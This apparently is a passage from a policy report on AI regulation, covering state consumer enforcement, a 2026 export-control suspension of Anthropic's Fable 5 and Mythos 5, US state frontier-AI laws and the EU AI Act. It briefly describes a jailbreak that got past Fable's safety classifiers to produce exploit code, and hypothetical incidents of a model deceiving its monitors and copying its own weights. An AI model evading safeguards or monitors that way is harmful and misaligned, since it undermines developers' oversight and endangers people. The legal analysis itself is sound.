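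Chatbots that pose as licensed professionals are another priority for state attorneys general. PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) summarises an analysis by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, which treats Pennsylvania's action against Character.AI as a landmark. States generally object when a company sells AI as a replacement for a doctor, but not when a doctor uses it.

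Florida's broader approach may spread. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) thinks the suit probably gives other plaintiffs a model to follow and shows legislators which chatbot features they might restrict, whether or not Florida wins.

### Whether general consumer law is enough

Many opponents of new AI laws say that existing laws already cover the harms that matter. Some supporters of regulation agree that existing laws cover AI. EPIC, for example, writes in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* that "No law has an AI exemption". In *Are Existing Consumer Protections Enough for AI?*, Brennen, Frazier and Vinals Musquera (2025) tested the claim in housing, employment, lending, insurance and the information environment. They found that a wide range of protections cover AI at least partly, with some gaps.

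The examples in Brennen and colleagues' review suggest that consumers are best protected where a specific law says what a company must do. A lender that refuses someone credit has to give specific reasons, whether a person or a model made the decision. Insurers had no comparable duty to test the accuracy of the models they used to set prices or decide claims, and no state required them to tell customers that AI was involved. Brennen and colleagues describe general consumer statutes as reactive because they do not require audits or impact assessments and may not be enforced until after harm has occurred. The review mostly concerns businesses that use AI to make decisions about people, so it is only indirect evidence about chatbots.

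Florida's case shows how late enforcement can come. The complaint blames GPT-4o for its part in five people's cases, including Adam Raine's, but OpenAI had removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, almost four months before the state sued. Penalties may still deter the next hurried launch, though they would be a stronger deterrent if companies could predict them.

Enforcement also needs staff. Three of the lawyers named on Florida's complaint work for a private firm, Keller Postman. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Congress in 2025 that he planned to reduce the agency to about 1,100 people. The agency's staff also review mergers and enforce consumer protection law in other industries.

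How the FTC applies Section 5 can change with political priorities. In 2024, under President Biden, the FTC acted against Rytr, whose AI tool could write fake product reviews, and the company accepted an order to stop offering that feature. Section 5 had not changed by December 2025, when the agency, under President Trump, cancelled the order, partly because it considered the order a burden on AI innovation. State attorneys general can partly offset such shifts by suing when the FTC will not, but most of them are elected and have political priorities of their own.

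The flexibility that makes these laws useful also leaves companies without a standard to meet. A homework chatbot that recommends a starvation diet one time in five is plainly unsafe for teenagers, but no developer can promise that its chatbot will never do so. Consumer law does not specify whether one time in 10,000 would be acceptable, or how to test for it. A settlement can set such requirements for the company that signs it, and other companies may copy them but have no duty to. The FTC can write binding rules for a whole industry, but Congress made the procedure for most rules on unfair or deceptive practices so slow that a rule could easily take years.

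## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

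Anthropic itself had already been restricting access to the technology. In April it announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, and offered it only to the partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for fixing software flaws before attackers could exploit them.

On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look like hacking. A bank in Glasswing could therefore use Mythos to attack the bank's own software and find security flaws, while Fable would probably refuse the same request from a bank outside the programme.

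### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June, a week before that release, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a framework under which developers could volunteer their models for review. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use a classified test of hacking ability to decide whether a model was a "covered frontier model". If it was, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the government and the developer would choose together.

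The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Another clause preserves agencies' existing powers. Commerce therefore did not breach the order when it used export law ten days later, although a developer who had relied on the statement might well have felt misled. A further clause prevents anyone from enforcing the order in court.

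The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define a covered frontier model and that a voluntary scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, the company complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had explained it only orally. Older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

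The concern came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards, and had used it to make Fable identify several software vulnerabilities. Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them, which Anthropic did not mention in its first statement.

Rozenshtein summarises the government's version, as told by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and presented the export controls as a reluctant last resort.

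Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other models could find them too. It later reported that all eight other models it tried could write the same exploit code, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but government testers could easily have checked it. If the result is right, keeping Fable from foreigners achieved very little.

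On 26 June the government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Four days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also interrupted ordinary coding work more often. The company had also promised the government expanded early access to new models, quick reports on serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official tests. Lutnick said publicly that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reported. The next developer could learn little from that statement about what it would have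 to do.

OpenAI had a similar experience, although it received no directive. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, having told the government which partners were taking part. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said that OpenAI had planned an open launch until the government asked for a limited one. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release.

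### How using a chatbot might be an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which require a licence to send certain goods, software and technology abroad. An export need not cross a border. If a company in California shows controlled technology to an Indian engineer in its office, this counts as an export to India, known as a "deemed export". Citizens and permanent residents are exempt, so the rule mainly affects people on temporary visas.

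BIS normally changes its rules by publishing a regulation that applies to everyone. But it can also send one company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that the company now needs a licence for a particular item. The requirement starts at once, without public consultation. BIS had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the Anthropic letter as they would an ordinary licence application.

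Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on a Harvard Law Review blog, identifies a mismatch between the letter and the regulation it cited. The regulation concerns military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter covered foreign nationals from every country and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. Commerce also cited a statutory power to impose interim controls on emerging technology, which looks like a better fit.

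It is also unclear whether a provider exports anything when a customer abroad uses its hosted model. A customer in Toronto receives answers, but the model stays on the provider's servers. The table lists what the government might treat as the export.

| Possible export | Argument for | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training | They are the technology itself | Customers never receive them, so a control would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign staff |
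| Access to the running model | A heavy user can train a rival model on its answers | BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules |
| Individual answers | Some might contain information needed to build hacking tools | The letter covered whole models, and most answers have nothing to do with hacking |

The letter depends mainly on the second theory, because it cut off all foreign access. A deemed export requires a company to "release" technology to a foreigner, and BIS has said that potential access is not a release. Commerce could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign developers of doing this.

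The essay responds by comparing the chatbot to ordinary software. Giving a foreign employee the finished version of a program is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. If the possibility of such laborious copying does not make sharing a program a controlled release, it is hard to see why it should make access to a chatbot one. Rozenshtein finds the legal framework plausible on its face but doubts that it covers remote use, because in January the House of Representatives thought it necessary to pass a bill extending export law to remote access. The government's reading of the text seems the weaker one, but it might have won anyway because courts often defer to the government on national security.

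### Why a nationality rule stopped everyone

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A provider may know a subscriber's email address, bank card and approximate location, but none of these proves citizenship. Location, for example, would misidentify an American student in Paris or a French student in Boston.

Business accounts are harder still. If the travel firm's booking assistant had run on Fable, every request would have come from the firm's software, and Anthropic would not have known the customer's nationality. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warned businesses that the restriction could cover such indirect use, including any internal tool that passes a foreign employee's request to the model.

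Researchers have proposed customer identity checks for AI, but mostly to identify who develops models rather than who uses them. One proposal would have cloud companies identify customers who rent computing to develop advanced models, much as banks identify account holders. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that the same companies could in principle check people who only use a model. That would be harder, because the customers who train models are few, large and easy to identify, whereas a hosted model receives an enormous number of small requests, many generated by software. Monitoring individual requests would also intrude much more on privacy.

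Anthropic could have kept Fable running for Americans if it had held proof of its users' nationality. That would have meant collecting passports or similar documents across a service with hundreds of millions of users, and the Character.AI bankruptcy shows where sensitive records can end up. Anthropic's business customers would have had to check their own staff and customers too. Such checks might also make these orders more common, because an order that inconvenienced only foreigners would do an administration much less political harm at home.

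### A security measure or a licence

An export lawyer writing in Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* finds the government's case persuasive. If officials believed that a jailbreak could give foreigners hacking capabilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and argue about the technical merits later. A needless suspension deprives customers of the newest model for a few weeks, but a working hacking tool could shut down a hospital. Anthropic had also spent two months warning publicly that Mythos was dangerous. As the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus put it, "eventually a government takes you at your word" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

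This is a good argument for an emergency power, but a weaker one for the way Commerce used it. A jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal, whom the order left free to use Fable. The government also reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable abilities.

The choice of Anthropic made people suspicious because the company was already in a dispute with the administration. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using its models, after it refused to let the Pentagon use them for "any lawful purpose" and asked for exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order, and some observers saw it as further punishment. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risk. That may be true, but it is hard to judge because Anthropic received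 no detailed written reasons.

Critics on both left and right think the administration has begun to license frontier models without admitting it. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a 26 June post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, calls the new system "de facto involuntary licensing" and says that nobody, including the administration, knows the requirements.

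The left-leaning Center for American Progress agrees that the framework is voluntary in name only. It worries that a president could block one company's model while approving a competitor's, or secretly give one party's national committee early access before an election. It concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and objects mainly to one person holding this power without public rules.

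The term "licensing system" arguably overstates how formal this process was. An ordinary licensing system has an application form, criteria, a deadline and usually an appeal, and Anthropic and OpenAI had none of these. The critics' best evidence is Kessler's statement to Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the route in the executive order, which makes it hard to describe that route as voluntary. Still, one directive and one request are a small sample, and the government may never contact a developer whose model is bad at hacking.

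Anthropic does not object to the government having the power to block a model. Days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed such a power for cases where outside assessment showed unacceptable risks, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. In its statement of 12 June, the company asked for "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Members of Congress have since introduced bills on the subject.

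Anthropic has also begun drafting a jailbreak severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would measure how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack still needs, and how easily someone could find the technique. Anthropic says the jailbreak Amazon found would score low on the first two measures. The government need not accept a scale written by the companies it oversees, but any published scale would have given Anthropic and Commerce specific criteria to argue about.

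### The unpublished framework

The administration said it had finished the framework by 1 August but did not publish it. On 7 August Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. The group sued on 1 September. According to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the group also wanted to know which companies take part and what legal authority the government relies on.

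The government soon produced 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly". On 30 October the government refused to hand over key documents, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list that came with the refusal, which covers 30 records totalling 60 pages. One is a seven-page document of 31 July called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", which the government withheld under the exemptions for classified information, information protected by another statute, and privileged internal documents.

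Some secrecy is reasonable. If the NSA published its hacking tests, developers could train their models to do badly on them, and hostile governments would learn which abilities worry the agency most. But this doesn't justify hiding how long a review takes, who decides, or whether a company can challenge the result. The exemption for internal documents generally does not cover a policy that an agency has adopted, so it looks like a poor fit for a finished framework. Either of the other two exemptions could still keep the document secret.

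### What customers and foreign governments could claim

Customers were unlikely to succeed in a claim against Anthropic because its terms let it withdraw a model without warning when the law requires it. Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for litigators, therefore sued the US government on 23 June. It said it had a "contractual right and license" to use Fable, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada, who would have lost access even if Anthropic had been able to apply the order by nationality.

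Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). That probably exaggerates the harm, since Fable had been on sale for three days and Anthropic's older models still worked. A firm that had built its product on one model for a year would have a stronger case.

The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion had asked a judge to cancel the order. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual procedure for challenging a federal agency, which probably explains why Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which left little of the order to cancel.

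Compensation would be even harder to get. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company had a valuable contract to buy steel, but the government requisitioned the mill's entire output for the First World War. The Supreme Court held that the government had frustrated the contract without taking it, and owed the buyer nothing. A business that lost a model to an export order would probably be owed nothing either. It can better protect itself by being ready to switch, and Greenberg Traurig advises companies to find out which of their tools depend on a frontier model and what each would use instead.

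Foreign governments have less to rely on. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but the order barred British users along with all other foreigners. World trade rules would be of little help, because they make an exception for a country's essential security interests. On 30 June, the day the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with Washington over which foreign Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5.

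Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that it is unclear whether the new framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, Britain might lose its early access to American models, which no British law obliges developers to provide.

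## The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois

The federal framework for reviewing frontier models is secret, but three states have passed public laws covering the same developers. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed that December, and Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026. All three concern disasters, such as a biological attack planned with a model's help, so they would not help the customer who lost 800 pounds on a fare.

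The laws share most of their wording. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, think the overlap matters more than the differences. New York's law was stricter when the governor signed it, but a March 2026 amendment brought it close to California's. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, so a first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, suspects that the three states coordinated. The Daily Herald reported that Illinois governor JB Pritzker, when signing his state's law, said Congress should pass similar legislation.

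The table compares the California law as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the amending bill published by the New York State Senate, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits a year later |
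| Covered models | More than 10^26 training operations | Same | Same |
| Who has the most duties | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
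| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. This matches the statutes, though Illinois's audit requirement goes further than any of these three elements.

### Which developers the laws cover

An operation here is a single addition or multiplication. Researchers usually estimate the number of operations used in training by multiplying the number of parameters (the model's weights) by the number of tokens in the training data (words or pieces of words), and then by 6. The 6 comes from the operations each parameter takes part in for each token, which are about two when the model processes the token and about four more when training corrects the model.

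Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

This is well above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but about a third of the state laws' threshold. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so the state laws would cover it. The laws also count later training. If the first developer used another 7 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, the total would be 1.06 × 10^26, just enough to make its model a frontier model.

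Some models use only a small share of their parameters for each token, and only that share counts in the estimate. If the trillion-parameter model used 50 billion parameters per token, training it would take 6 × 10^24 operations, about 6% of the threshold, though it might still be very capable. A developer can also distil a large model into a smaller one that takes far less computation to train. New York's law originally covered distilled models, but the March amendment removed them, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026). The three laws would therefore probably miss a model like o1-mini, as SB 1047 would have. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

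Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are those that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A smaller developer of a frontier model must publish basic facts about it, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But in all three states, only large developers face civil penalties for breaking these rules. A startup that had raised billions of dollars but had little revenue could train a covered model, fail to report a serious incident and owe no civil penalty unless the state could use another statute.

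The revenue test is easy to check from a company's accounts, and it spares small companies paperwork. But training at this scale costs at least tens of millions of dollars, so a company that can pay for it probably has the money to file incident reports too.

### What developers must publish

A large developer must publish a safety framework, a document describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, what it then does, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased models from theft. New York requires the framework to describe these "in detail". The developer must also send the state regular confidential summaries of any assessment of risks from internal deployment.

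With each new model, any frontier developer must publish a short report on matters such as the model's intended uses and the restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and their results. It can put all this in the system card, the technical document that developers usually publish with a model. It can redact trade secrets and security details, but must explain why and keep the full version for five years.

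The laws also require a large developer to comply with its own framework. Suppose it promises not to release a model that can guide a novice through making nerve gas until outside experts have tested the safeguards. If it skips the test, each state can seek a penalty. If it had promised only to "consider" outside testing, skipping the test would not violate its framework, so a cautious company lawyer will probably recommend the vaguer promise.

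A developer can also change its framework, and it has 30 days to publish a material change with a justification. The wording seems to let a company drop the nerve gas test, release the model the next day, and publish the change and its justification four weeks later. In the meantime, the laws would still forbid the company from making misleading statements about its compliance, and its report on the model would have to summarise the risk assessments it had done.

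### What counts as a catastrophe

All three laws define catastrophic risk in the same way. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will contribute materially to one of two outcomes: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

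- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The laws exclude risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful federal government activity, and from harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in share prices does not count as property loss. An earlier version of SB 53 set the threshold for human harm at more than 100 deaths, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

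Developers must report a "critical safety incident", and there are four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

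The next table applies these definitions to a theft, a suicide and a failure at a hospital, with some variations.

| Event | Reportable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A spy copies a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No | Theft counts only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| The thief uses the copy in an attack that injures someone | Yes | The theft has now resulted in bodily injury |
| A model deceives its monitors and copies its own weights to an outside server | Probably | Deception can count without any injury |
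| A user dies by suicide after months of chatting | Almost certainly not | One death, with no loss of control in the ordinary sense |
| The provider's servers fail for a week, and a patient dies at a hospital that relies on the service | No | The model did nothing |
| A model escapes its developer's control and disables the hospital's computers for a week, and a patient dies | Yes | Loss of control caused a death |

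The first row is the most surprising, because a thief who has the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the state would surely want to know before anyone used it in an attack. The injury requirement excludes trivial cases, such as an employee opening a file without permission, but so would a duty to report any theft of a complete set of weights.

The suicide does not meet the definitions. Even sixty suicides among one chatbot's users would not, because they would be sixty separate incidents and encouraging suicide is usually a separate crime from murder. Regulators are also unlikely to treat the suicide as a "loss of control". The laws do not define the phrase, so a lawyer might argue that it covers a chatbot that ignored its safety training, but that reading would make almost any harmful answer that led to an injury reportable. California's companion chatbot law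 would not alert the state to the death either, because the annual reports it requires count referrals to crisis services, not deaths.

Leaving out the server failure is reasonable, because a hospital needs a backup for any supplier it depends on. Howell (2026) argues in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* that managing risk in the industries that apply AI is as important as managing the risks of frontier models. A health regulator could require hospitals to be able to work for a week without the service, whatever caused the failure.

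The definitions also exclude many near misses. Florida's motion against OpenAI cites a break-in by the company's agents at Hugging Face. Developers do not have to report such a break-in unless someone was hurt, the damage exceeded $1 billion, or the model deceived its developer in a sufficiently alarming way. Aviation regulators learn a lot from near collisions, but these laws give states much less information of that kind about AI.

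### Who learns about an incident

California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois give it 72 hours from when it has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred. From January 2027, a developer operating in all three states will in practice have to meet the shorter deadline. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states require the developer to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

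Incident reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, and to the emergency management agency and attorney general in Illinois. The public cannot obtain the reports through records requests. Each state will publish an annual summary with the companies' names removed. If a model deceives its developer, a bank that uses the model may learn only that an unnamed developer had an incident that year.

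Keeping incident reports secret makes some sense, because it makes companies more willing to report and a detailed account might teach attackers how to repeat an incident. But customers may need to protect themselves long before the annual summary appears, and none of the laws requires the developer to warn them.

### Employees who speak up

California and Illinois forbid developers to punish or silence "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may tell the authorities about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal way to report concerns and monthly updates on the company's response.

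This partly makes up for the narrow definition of an incident. A security engineer who learns that someone has stolen the weights of a model capable of helping with a biological weapon could probably tell California's attorney general and keep her job, even though her employer has no duty to report the theft.

An engineer on another team who overhears the same news is not a covered employee. In California, she has only the state's general whistleblower law. Illinois has amended its general whistleblower law to protect any employee who discloses a violation of SB 315, but this might not help her, because the developer violates nothing by keeping quiet about the theft. New York's final law has no whistleblower section, though earlier drafts did, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

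The Illinois Act also seems to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts whistleblowers' reports from public records requests by referring to Section 30, but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. Someone requesting the reports could argue that the exemption doesn't cover them.

### The Illinois audit

From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has substantially complied with the Act's section on frameworks and disclosure. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls these "safety audits of frontier AI models", which is broader than what the text describes. A developer could receive a clean audit after releasing a model that can help make nerve gas, if its framework allows the release.

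The auditor should still catch some things that the public cannot, because it sees the redacted passages and can ask whether tests described in a system card took place. It must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the staff responsible for the framework have real authority. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

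The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one the following year. Audits of company accounts have the same problem, but regulators supervise the firms that do them. Illinois requires only that auditors follow accepted standards and have demonstrated competence, including experience of working with people who know frontier safety. Few firms are likely to have much of this experience by 2028.

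New York does not require an audit, but its new office can make rules and add reporting requirements that serve safety and transparency. It might be able to require developers to report stolen model weights without new legislation. A large developer will also need a current disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. Unlike a safety licence, the statement mostly lists owners and contacts, and the Act does not let the office refuse it because a model is dangerous. The penalty for operating without one is $1,000 a day, plus the developer's unpaid share of the office's running costs.

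### The first year of SB 53

Very little is publicly known about how SB 53 has worked. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first summary of incidents until 2027, and the underlying reports are confidential. No enforcement action appears to be public.

Frameworks are easier to find, but they are hard to attribute to the law, because SB 53 itself states that the major developers had already adopted and published them voluntarily. It would be more plausible to credit the law if a company that had never published a framework now did so, or if a company abandoned a release because it would breach its framework. Outsiders would probably never hear about an abandoned release.

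*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. Several of those choices are due around 1 January 2027, when the Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions and the attorney general prepares the first summary of whistleblowers' reports. If the summary of incidents lists none, developers may have had a safe year, they may have missed something, or the definition of an incident may be too narrow to cover what went wrong.

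### Is transparency enough?

Supporters think disclosure is a sensible first step because it costs companies little. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* observes that much of SB 53 puts into law what large companies already claim to do, and so makes competition fairer. A developer that skips a month of testing for weapons knowledge, for example, gets to market before competitors that do the tests. SB 53 would at least require it to publish what it had assessed, so customers could compare developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says a consensus on safety frameworks is emerging, with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as well.

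SB 53 requires developers to produce documents, make reports and be honest. It mentions "due care" only in its opening findings, so Brookings goes too far in saying that the law turns debates about AI safety into a duty of care. SB 1047 would have created such a duty by requiring developers to take reasonable care.

Critics who want stronger rules object that a developer with a lax framework can follow it perfectly and still release a dangerous model. The penalties are also small, since $1 million is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest "large" developer and a much smaller share for the biggest.

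The usual reply is that nobody knew in 2025 what safety level to require, and that tests written into a statute that year would soon have been out of date. This is a good reason to begin with disclosure, but it weakens with each year of published frameworks and test results, because legislators can see what the more careful companies do and require the others to do the same. Published frameworks may also help courts. In a negligence case, a claimant could cite the precautions that rival developers describe and ask why the defendant took none. None of the three laws changes the right to bring such claims.

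Other critics think the laws already require too much. Before Newsom signed SB 53, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argued in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, that bills in California and New York risked imposing costs outside those states that far outweighed the local benefits. They thought this might violate the Constitution, which gives Congress the power to regulate trade between states. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, quoted in Reason, compares state laws to laboratory experiments: "Once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment." In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls a patchwork of state rules costly and confusing and wants one federal statute to replace it.

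The complaint that state AI laws form a patchwork is not very convincing for these three laws. Their definitions are almost identical, one framework could satisfy all of them, and the heaviest duties apply to companies with more than half a billion dollars in revenue. For such a company, duplication means some extra forms, two registration fees and the Illinois audit. The complaint would be stronger if many more states added their own audits and definitions. Connecticut has already passed SB 5, which also regulates frontier developers, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*.

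The constitutional argument has been harder to make since *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, although nearly all the farmers affected were in other states. New York has also limited its law to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. MultiState thinks this limit may help the law in court, but it excludes very little in practice because any popular chatbot operates in New York. Companies that want relief from the state laws probably have a better chance in Congress, which can override those laws.

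## The European Union: rules for models, services and defective products

Since August 2025, five months before California's law took effect, the European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers that offer frontier models there. The Act also covers chatbots and certain uses of AI, and older laws on data, consumers and products still apply. One service can easily fall under five European laws, yet some of the harms described in earlier sections would still go unreported or uncompensated.

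### Duties along the supply chain

The AI Act distinguishes models from systems. A system is something people can use, such as ChatGPT or the travel firm's booking assistant, and the model is the trained component inside it.

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must keep technical documentation, give businesses that build on the model the information they need, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can apply these extra duties to a model below the threshold if it is capable enough. They could therefore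 cover a small but strong model like o1-mini, which the American state laws would probably miss.

Most large developers show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed in full and Meta refused to sign.

The Act's rules for a system depend on what it does. The provider of a chatbot must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. Much heavier duties, such as risk management and human oversight, apply to "high-risk" uses, which include hiring, education and access to essential services.

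A recruiter who turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants can take on the duties of a high-risk provider. The original provider must then help with documents and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not make its system high-risk. A clause like OpenAI's ban on using answers about people for hiring decisions might free a provider from helping the recruiter, even though the recruiter knows far less about the model.

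The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a simplification package, changed several of the Act's deadlines in July 2026. According to the law firm Steptoe, it did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models. The table gives the current dates, including those for product liability.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, including harmful manipulation |
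| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models; models already on the market have until August 2027 |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of the model duties; chatbots must disclose that they are AI |
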